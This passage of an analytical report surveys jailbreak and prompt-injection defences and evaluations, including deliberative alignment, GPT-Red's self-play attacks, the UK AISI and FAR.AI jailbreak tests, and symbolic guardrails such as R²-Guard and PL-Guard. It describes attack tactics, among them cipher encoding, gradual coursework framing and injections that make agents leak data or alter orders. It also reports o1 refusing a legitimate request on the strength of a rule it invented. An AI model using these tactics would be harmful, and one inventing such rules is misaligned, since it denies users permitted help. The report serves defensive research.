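In o1's system card, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with the older GPT-4o. On a difficult set of forbidden requests, the share of safe responses rose from 71.3% to 92%. The model also answered slightly more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (94%, up from 92.4%), so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything. OpenAI also reported significant gains on four sets of known jailbreaks. All of these tests were static. Because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety training, the comparison also can't show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment.

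OpenAI also trained o1 to give the company's instructions priority over developers' instructions, and developers' instructions priority over users'. In one test, the model was told to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal an answer, while a simulated student tried to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o withheld the answer in 33% of cases and o1 in 95%. But o1 did worse when the system message told it to keep a phrase secret and a developer's message tried to extract it. GPT-4o protected the phrase in 82% of cases and o1 in 70%.

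A rule that a model has learned is less dependable than one that a program looks up. When OpenAI checked about 100,000 responses from an early version of o1 for signs of deception, it found 91 in which the model had withheld information because of a policy it had made up. One user asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university, and o1 refused because its reasoning had wrongly classed the request as academic cheating. Such errors were rare, at 0.09% of responses, and these made the model too cautious. But a model that can invent a rule might also fail to apply a real one, or accept an exception that an attacker has invented.

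Research on open models suggests why reasoning might help. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues had models with ordinary refusal training generate N answers to each unfamiliar jailbreak, then selected the best. Safety improved substantially as N increased, and they concluded that the models had enough knowledge of safety but did not use it consistently. The experiment can't fully establish this, because a model that refuses a jailbreak only 30% of the time has about a 94% chance of refusing at least once in eight independent answers, whether or not it understands why it should refuse. Still, the models could often produce a correct response, which makes it more plausible that training could get them to do so more reliably.

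### Safe completions

By August 2025, OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with safe completions, according to the model's system card. This method rewards helpfulness multiplied by safety and keeps deliberative alignment's training on written policies. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational details, and refusing politely with a reason and an alternative.

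An example with invented scores shows what the reward encourages. Suppose a user asks how to set off a firework charge remotely:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| General advice and where to find a licensed expert | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Partial instructions, a borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

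The general advice scores higher overall here, but if its helpfulness score had been only 0.4, it would have scored lower than the borderline answer. The formula lets a very helpful answer make up for a small lapse in safety, so the grader's judgement of partial violations is important.

Yuan and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison than the one between o1 and GPT-4o. They trained two versions of a model identically except for the safety method, and tested both on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The version trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other version refused flatly. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal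 activities, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

The two production models, GPT-5 and o3, differed in more than their safety training. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less serious. On prompts related to biological risk, a grading model rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's to be safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

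Severity matters for jailbreaks because an attacker who gets only general advice may still lack the details needed to build a weapon. However, Yuan and colleagues tested the models on prompts that users had already written, not on attackers who adapted to the new training. A harder test would be a tactic they describe, in which the attacker presents a harmful project as coursework or security research, begins with a general discussion, and gradually asks for materials and quantities. A model trained to always offer something useful gives such an attacker a starting point, even if its training also discourages it from helping with the last steps.

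The methods that companies have documented in their main products therefore had easier published tests than most of the research prototypes:

| Method | What the model learns | Attacks in the main published test | Documented commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | To refuse prompts found by automated search | Mostly adaptive, by program | None |
| Latent adversarial training | To refuse despite disturbed activations | Mostly adaptive, by program | None |
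| Circuit breakers | To leave the internal states that produce harmful text | Static and adaptive, by program | Gray Swan's Cygnet |
| Deliberative alignment | To recall and apply a written policy | Static | OpenAI's o-series |
| Safe completions | To help as far as the policy allows | Static | GPT-5 |

### An attacker that learns

OpenAI has since used adaptive attacks to train its commercial models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a language model trained only to attack other models. It learns through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by competing. GPT-Red earns a reward when it makes a defending model fail, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. This is again a min-max problem, but both sides are now learned models, and the attacker can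 write any text that the scenario allows.

The attacks are prompt injections, not requests for prohibited information. In a typical scenario, GPT-Red controls part of a web page, an email or a file, and tries to make an agent send private data to an outside server. It sends an attack, observes the response and revises it. OpenAI used as much computation on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs.

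OpenAI tested GPT-Red in unfamiliar situations by recreating a published competition in which people had tried to inject instructions into agents. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. In 2024, Li and colleagues had found that people were far better than programs at breaking the defences of the time. The two studies used different kinds of attack, but the reversal suggests that withstanding human testers is no longer enough reason to put much trust in a defence. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that managed a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

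OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, and its models have become much harder to attack in this way. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI says the training did not reduce general capabilities or make the model refuse more legitimate requests.

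At a success rate of 0.05%, an attacker would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries if the attempts were independent. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker used in this test. R2D2 likewise did very well against GCG, whose attacks it had trained on, and much worse against PAIR. GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than GCG's, so GPT-5.6's training probably carries over better to other attackers, but measuring how much better would require a test against a strong attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

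Self-play might also be harder to use against jailbreaks. In prompt injection, a program can often tell whether an attack worked, such as by checking whether the agent sent the file. Judging a jailbreak would probably require a learned grader. An attacking model could then earn rewards by producing answers that only look dangerous to the grader, and the defender would learn to block those instead of the answers that are actually dangerous.

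## How far the gains hold against determined attackers

Outside testers have attacked the leading models with methods the developers did not choose. They found that a few companies have made jailbreaks much harder to find, especially for biological weapons, while other companies' models can still be jailbroken with attacks assembled from public material. How well the best models appear to resist jailbreaks depends largely on whether the attacker can learn from failed attempts.

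### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best-known measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems. The institute's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. They found one in every system they tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

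The time they needed had risen sharply, however. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke one leading model in 10 minutes, while another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The first model had a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new universal jailbreak. The institute links this progress to extra layers of safeguards, including deliberative alignment and Constitutional Classifiers, and to the companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

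The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it does not measure the whole industry's rate of progress. It also starts from a low base, because the first developer had left a publicly known weakness open. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended domains, and the institute's experts often found jailbreaks much faster in other domains, even in the same model. Seven hours is only about one working day for a single expert, though the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

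The same publication quantifies the weak relationship Davies described between a model's capability and its robustness. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

### 1,500 attacks on four models

FAR.AI's comparison of July 2026 tested more attacks but did not let them adapt. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote a program that combines them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500. Each combination then went through three stages, separately for each model and each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and computer security):

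1. Try the combination on 8 harmful requests, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if it works on at least 12.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain, and count it as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of them, or 54.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
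|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

These counts include every combination that was universal in at least one domain. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations qualified, compared with 6% of the random ones. The two sets of attacks succeeded in very similar patterns across models and domains (rank correlation 0.93), so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also exposed. A low-effort random search can therefore show where a poorly defended model is weak, but it greatly understates how severe those weaknesses are.

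Timm and colleagues calculated the average cost by dividing what they spent attacking a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This covers the model's fees but not the work of building the attack program. Their second estimate is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and pays to confirm that it is reliable. For computer security, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $24 and the second estimate at $206. The dollar figures are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The ranking stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

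Resistance to jailbreaks varied almost as much between domains as between companies. The random search found no universal combination in biology against any of the four models. By the second estimate, breaking the other domains cost $102 to $206 in Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Progress between versions was also uneven. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains the newer model was no better or worse.

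The automatic judge affects how to read these numbers. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human reviewers on 600 answers, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak with a true success rate α would have a measured rate of

0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α)

To reach the 75% threshold on this measure, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. The judge probably misses fewer successes from strong jailbreaks, because ten of them passed the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, some of biology's apparent advantage may come from the judge. The judge is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because people checked 100 random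 answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### What zero in 1,000 can show

Suppose that a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks against a model. The chance that 1,000 random combinations include none of them is

(1 − p)^1,000

If the true share p is 0.3%, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 tries is about 5%. Someone who finds nothing in 1,000 tries can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

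The random search found universal jailbreaks at a rate of 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates are at least 20 times and 6 times the upper limit for the other two models, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from the companies that made those two, also had no universal jailbreaks in either set of attacks.

But a share below 0.3% can still be a large number of combinations. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The limit also holds only for combinations drawn in this way from these techniques. It doesn't apply to attacks built from other techniques, or to the expert's 500, which one person chose and which weren't a random sample.

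The largest gap is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because of their cost, though they note that these can be especially effective against the most robust models. Many published defences have failed once attackers adapted to them. The $14,200 is a lower limit for someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's program, but an expert who charged $500 an hour and needed seven hours would cost $3,500.

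### The same model under expert attack

GPT-5.6 Sol shows most clearly how much the attacker matters. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a few days before FAR.AI tested the model, describes several rounds of testing by the UK AI Security Institute. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for computer security, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact.

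Results for the previous model, GPT-5.5, were similar. The institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious security request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet the model withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

The two sets of results are compatible because the testers had different advantages. The institute knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An example with invented numbers shows why such feedback matters. Suppose that an attack has to get past three independent safeguards, and that one in ten variations gets past each. A random variation gets past all three with probability

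0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

so an attacker who searches blindly needs 1,000 tries on average. If the attacker learns which safeguard stopped each attempt and can deal with them separately, about 10 tries for each will do, or 30 in total. A success rate of 0.1% is well within the limit that FAR.AI's result allows. The example assumes that solving one problem doesn't bring back another, which makes the attacker's job look easier than it is.

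Ordinary attackers don't see the classifiers' labels, so the institute's speed overstates how quickly a criminal would succeed, although attackers can still learn something from whether the model refuses. The tests also differed in that FAR.AI sent a request with at most a prewritten follow-up and graded the text that came back, while the institute had the model carry out long tasks as well. By the time FAR.AI began, OpenAI had worked to fix the specific jailbreaks that the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Stanislav Fort likewise says that such a patch blocks particular attacks but not others of the same kind.

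The institute's findings complicate OpenAI's reasoning about risk. The company says it worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and needing a new jailbreak for each would quickly add to the attacker's work. A universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long task removes that obstacle. OpenAI therefore concentrates on finding such jailbreaks first, and spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for them. With the safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best one from this search, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10% of the tasks, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards against this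 attack.

OpenAI's monitors are also weaker in computer security than in biology. On sets of deliberately difficult examples, they caught 94.8% of high-risk biological content but only 80.6% of high-risk security content, so the share they missed was nearly four times as large in security. This fits Gleave's view that security is harder to defend than biology.

### Which layer is getting stronger

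The outer safeguards seem to account for most of the recent improvement at OpenAI. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the company's conversational attacks about as well as its recent predecessors did. In biology, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the newer model also refused far fewer harmless requests. OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, and says its security safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before.

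A later test shows why developers want several layers. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an independent assessment of the flagship model that OpenAI released on November 17. SecureBio received several versions of the model. An early version with the external biological classifiers disabled rarely refused one set of dangerous biology requests, whereas previous models had refused in the same situation. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Every version with full production safeguards had refused them from the start.

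The classifiers would therefore have compensated for the fault if OpenAI had released the early version. But the episode also shows that a model can lose a safety behaviour from one version to the next. Testers had to switch off the classifiers to find the loss, which a test of the complete product would not have revealed.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

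The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. In late June the administration allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

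During those weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier for the behaviour in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says the few remaining answers may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Training the classifier took less than three weeks, but customers had no access to Fable 5 in the meantime. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, which added to the false refusals that Fable 5's wide safety margin was already causing.

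Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was never serious. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. At the end of June, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although Anthropic thinks no model can be completely immune.

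The dispute was partly about how to judge a jailbreak's severity, for which the industry has no accepted scale. In a later post, Anthropic proposed one for computer security, with levels from 0 to 4. The level depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would probably get a 0.

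On this scale, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic gives the example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, that would have been a serious jailbreak. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the level would be 0. The approach makes sense for measuring added harm, but it also makes a company's jailbreaks look less severe when its competitors' models are easy to misuse.

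Kahn considers the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks at least as severe as the one that led to the controls on Fable 5. The institute found them with privileged access and reported them to OpenAI before the launch, whereas the Amazon researchers broke a model that was already on sale. Even so, the government's reaction to the report is a poor measure of how weak Fable 5's safeguards were.

### Break rates at the end of 2026

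The newest comparable figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often a single attempt at a jailbreak succeeds. Gray Swan, which tests AI models for harmful capabilities, has run its chemical and biological tests on 54 models. Three of the results from November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
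| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success in biology after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. One success on one request is much less than a universal jailbreak, so these rates don't contradict FAR.AI's zero counts of universal jailbreaks. In all three models, biological requests succeeded more often than chemical ones, the reverse of what FAR.AI found for Grok and Gemini. The models and questions were different, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that biology is always better defended than chemistry.

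Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people can adapt their attacks. The latest ran from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The contest shows that real attempts are far from independent. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. A small number of participants may have sent most of the messages, or a few may have been much more skilled than the rest. Either way, an average success rate is a poor guide to what the best attackers can do, and they matter most for a universal jailbreak.

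Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on December 1 that combines five evaluations to compare 56 models. The index rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same subject, with more weight on the refusals. One of the five evaluations applies common jailbreak techniques, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated ones later. For now, a high score shows that a model can resist familiar attacks while still answering harmless requests, which is much easier than resisting an expert.

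### Models with weak defences

Some developers have made little of this progress. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) describe attacking DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but each of three attacks got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of cases in every domain tested. The most successful was a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The other two took 45 minutes and two and a half hours to develop.

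DeepSeek had done little better more than a year earlier. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1 and all 50 had worked. The company's models have since become much more capable. CAISI calls DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it has evaluated. In its tests, V4 Pro answered 90% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, but was well behind GPT-5.5 in computer security. Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy to write many of the harmful requests for the comparison of the four commercial models.

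Open weights make the problem worse. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without external filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without any safety classifiers for this reason. But open weights don't fully explain DeepSeek's results, because Struppek and colleagues attacked the version that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. DeepSeek could have put classifiers around that version, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with theirs.

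A poorly defended model also reduces the benefit of a well-defended one, since an attacker can switch to it when the other refuses. The UK AI Security Institute thinks strong safeguards can still give governments and companies time to prepare. If the most capable models are well defended, dangerous abilities become widely available only when cheaper or less protected models catch up. The institute puts the lag between the best closed and open models at four to eight months.

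### Strong domains and ordinary crimes

Even the companies with the best safeguards concentrate them on a few subjects. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government programmes for Congress. In spring 2026, the office tried to get plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the four services and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. All four produced plans the office considered feasible, each in under 12 hours.

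The office needed only one usable plan, not a universal jailbreak, and the testers could spend hours on it. The grid plans involved a drone and firearms, which lie outside the chemical, biological and security domains that developers defend most heavily. The tests show how much harm lies outside those domains, but not that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which were released later, have weak defences against biological weapons.

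Defenses against questions about biological weapons are still uneven across the industry. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. No model resisted every attack, and the highest attack success rate was 88%.

Stronger refusals also obstruct legitimate scientists. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones, so every combination let through more than a third of the hazardous tasks. A high refusal rate is therefore not good evidence that a safeguard can distinguish hazardous tasks from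 routine ones.

These comparisons soon go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its refusal test changed from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around the models. Adjusting them this way lets a developer respond to a new attack without waiting for the next model, but a result from July may no longer describe the product in December. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is still no agreed way to decide whether safeguards work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

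Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models at the end of November 2026 until its misuse filters improve, Eadicicco reported. Four months earlier, Fable 5 had withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks.

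## Symbolic and hybrid defences tried against jailbreaks

No content safeguard documented by the leading AI companies uses a logic program to decide whether an answer is harmful. Academic researchers have built several that do since 2024, and their results give some idea of what explicit rules add. Most are hybrids in which a neural model scores the text and rules turn the scores into a verdict. The tests used small models and few adaptive attacks, so the results are hard to compare with those for Claude or GPT-5.6.

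### Word lists and scripts

The simplest symbolic filter blocks any text that contains a forbidden word or pattern. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call this "syntactic" censorship because it depends on a text's form, not its meaning. A user can get around it by telling the model to shift every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "bomb" becomes "erpe", which isn't on the list of forbidden words.

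A related filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text a low probability. It catches the strings of odd tokens that GCG adds to a prompt. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), notes that the filter is limited to such attacks, since a fluent jailbreak looks like ordinary prose.

Developers can also write a script that sets which replies may follow each kind of question. A program can enforce the script exactly, but a learned component usually has to classify the user's question. Glukhov and colleagues describe the strictest version, in which the system accepts and returns only texts from an approved set. This is secure if someone has checked every combination, but the model then works like a large lookup table. It might suit a bank's help page but would be useless as a general assistant.

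Fixed rules also don't adapt when attackers change their methods. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) replaces such rules with a system that builds and revises its own knowledge base about attacks, and reports detecting 93.9% of jailbreaks from more than ten families.

### R²-Guard: rules that connect learned scores

Kang and Li (2025) argued in *R2-Guard* that ordinary harm classifiers are weak partly because they treat categories such as "self-harm" and "instructions for self-harm" as unrelated. Their system pools the scores of several existing detectors, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's LlamaGuard, and adds 52 rules. Of these, 35 connect a category to the verdict (self-harm implies unsafe), and 17 connect categories to each other (instructions for self-harm imply self-harm).

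The rules are not absolute. Each has a weight w, and the system considers every combination of true and false statements, called a possible world. It multiplies the probability that the detectors' scores give to a world by e^w for each rule that the world obeys. The probability that the text is unsafe is then

total for the worlds where "unsafe" is true ÷ total for all worlds

Suppose the detectors give "self-harm" a score of 0.6 and "unsafe" a score of 0.4, and the only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe. With a weight of 5, close to the average that R²-Guard learned, e^w is about 148:

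| Self-harm? | Unsafe? | From the scores | Obeys the rule? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Yes | 35.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Yes | 23.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | No | 0.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | Yes | 35.6 |

The result is (23.7 + 35.6) ÷ 95.3, or about 62%. The rule makes the third world almost impossible, which changes the verdict from probably safe to probably unsafe. The number of worlds doubles with each new statement, so Kang and Li also built a version that handles loosely related categories in separate groups. It was as accurate as the original and took about 6% of the reasoning time.

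They then measured how many harmful requests the system detected, with and without jailbreaks:

| Attack | LlamaGuard alone | Pooled detectors, no rules | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 88.3% | 100% |
| GCG, five versions | 36–71% | 66–81% | 97–100% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from existing jailbreaks | 73.8% | 80.2% | 94.5% |
| PAIR | 49.1% | 55.7% | 58.3% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | 10.1% | 27.8% | 36.9% |

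R²-Guard's rules made a large difference against GCG and AutoDAN. One version of GCG was partly adaptive, because Kang and Li optimised it against a small model trained to imitate R²-Guard. R²-Guard still caught 97% of those prompts. But PAIR and TAP, which reword the request, often got past it, and the rules added only about 3 and 9 percentage points, respectively, to what the pooled detectors caught. Kang and Li note that rewording can make a request less harmful, such as by changing a gun into a water gun. This may explain part of the drop, but they did not measure how much.

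The test set contained only harmful requests, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A rule of the form "self-harm implies unsafe" can only raise the probability of "unsafe", for harmless texts as well as harmful ones, and Kang and Li give no false refusal rate at the threshold they used. But they report how well the system ranked harmful texts above harmless ones in six other collections, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The pooled detectors scored 0.833, the 35 direct rules raised this to 0.841, and all 52 rules raised it to 0.882. The rules therefore improved the ranking as well as raising the probability of "unsafe", and most of the improvement came from the links between categories.

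The comparison also included logic tensor networks, an older neurosymbolic method that d'Avila Garcez helped develop. They scored 0.835, hardly better than the pooled detectors without rules, and detected 20.2% of TAP's prompts.

### PL-Guard: a logic program as the judge

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, gave the rules a more central role. Their system, published in August 2026, is close to Goertzel's proposal in that a neural model describes a conversation and a logic program decides what follows:

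1. Before anyone uses the system, its developers turn a written policy into predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, and rules that connect them. The main version has 16 predicates.
2. The main model drafts a reply to the user's request.
3. For each predicate, a language model reads the request and the draft and predicts whether the next token is "True" or "False". If q(T) and q(F) are the probabilities of those tokens, the predicate's score is q(T) ÷ (q(T) + q(F)).
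4. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, applies the rules to the scores. One rule makes a reply unsafe if the request seeks help with computer abuse and the reply gives steps.
5. If any rule for unsafe replies scores above 0.5, the system tells the main model to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if a rule for excessive refusal scores above 0.5, it tells the model to answer helpfully.

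The system uses only the strongest rule of each kind, because weak suspicions can add up to a false alarm. If eight independent rules each had a 10% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

In one case, the draft was a refusal to answer "How do I blow up a balloon?" The language model scored the statement that the draft was a refusal at 0.867 and the statement that the context was harmless at 0.621. ProbLog multiplied the scores to get 0.54, just above the threshold, so the system prompted the main model to answer.

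Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, many of which only sound dangerous. The main model was Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters. Phi-3 also scored the predicates and acted as the judge in a rival system that asks a language model directly whether a draft breaks the policy. A separate model graded the final replies:

| Method | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused or limited | Time per request |
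|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% (44) | 2.0% (5) | 12 seconds |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0% (0) | 33.2% (83) | 15 seconds |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) | 33 seconds |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) | 30 seconds |

Compared with the language-model judge, PL-Guard stopped 11 more harmful replies and blocked 23 more harmless requests. Chatterji and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because giving harmful help is worse than blocking a harmless request. But the judge could probably have stopped more harmful replies if it had been allowed to refuse as often, so the comparison can't show that logic improved the judgement.

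More detailed rules improved results up to a point. A version with 4 predicates helped with 2.0% of harmful requests and refused 16.4% of harmless ones, while a version with 24 predicates did no better than the one with 16.

The harmful requests in XSTest are direct questions, and nobody rewrote them to get past PL-Guard. The results therefore provide no evidence about how well the system resists static or adaptive jailbreaks.

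### Rules over a model's internal features

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025), also known as ConceptGuard, applies logical rules to a model's activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Aswal and Hudelot trained the autoencoder on 1,500 harmful prompts to Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Of the autoencoder's 8,192 features, 473 were active often enough to use, and 134 of those seemed to respond to meaningful content. The system counts a feature as "on" when its activation is far above its average, then uses a logical rule to decide whether to block the prompt.

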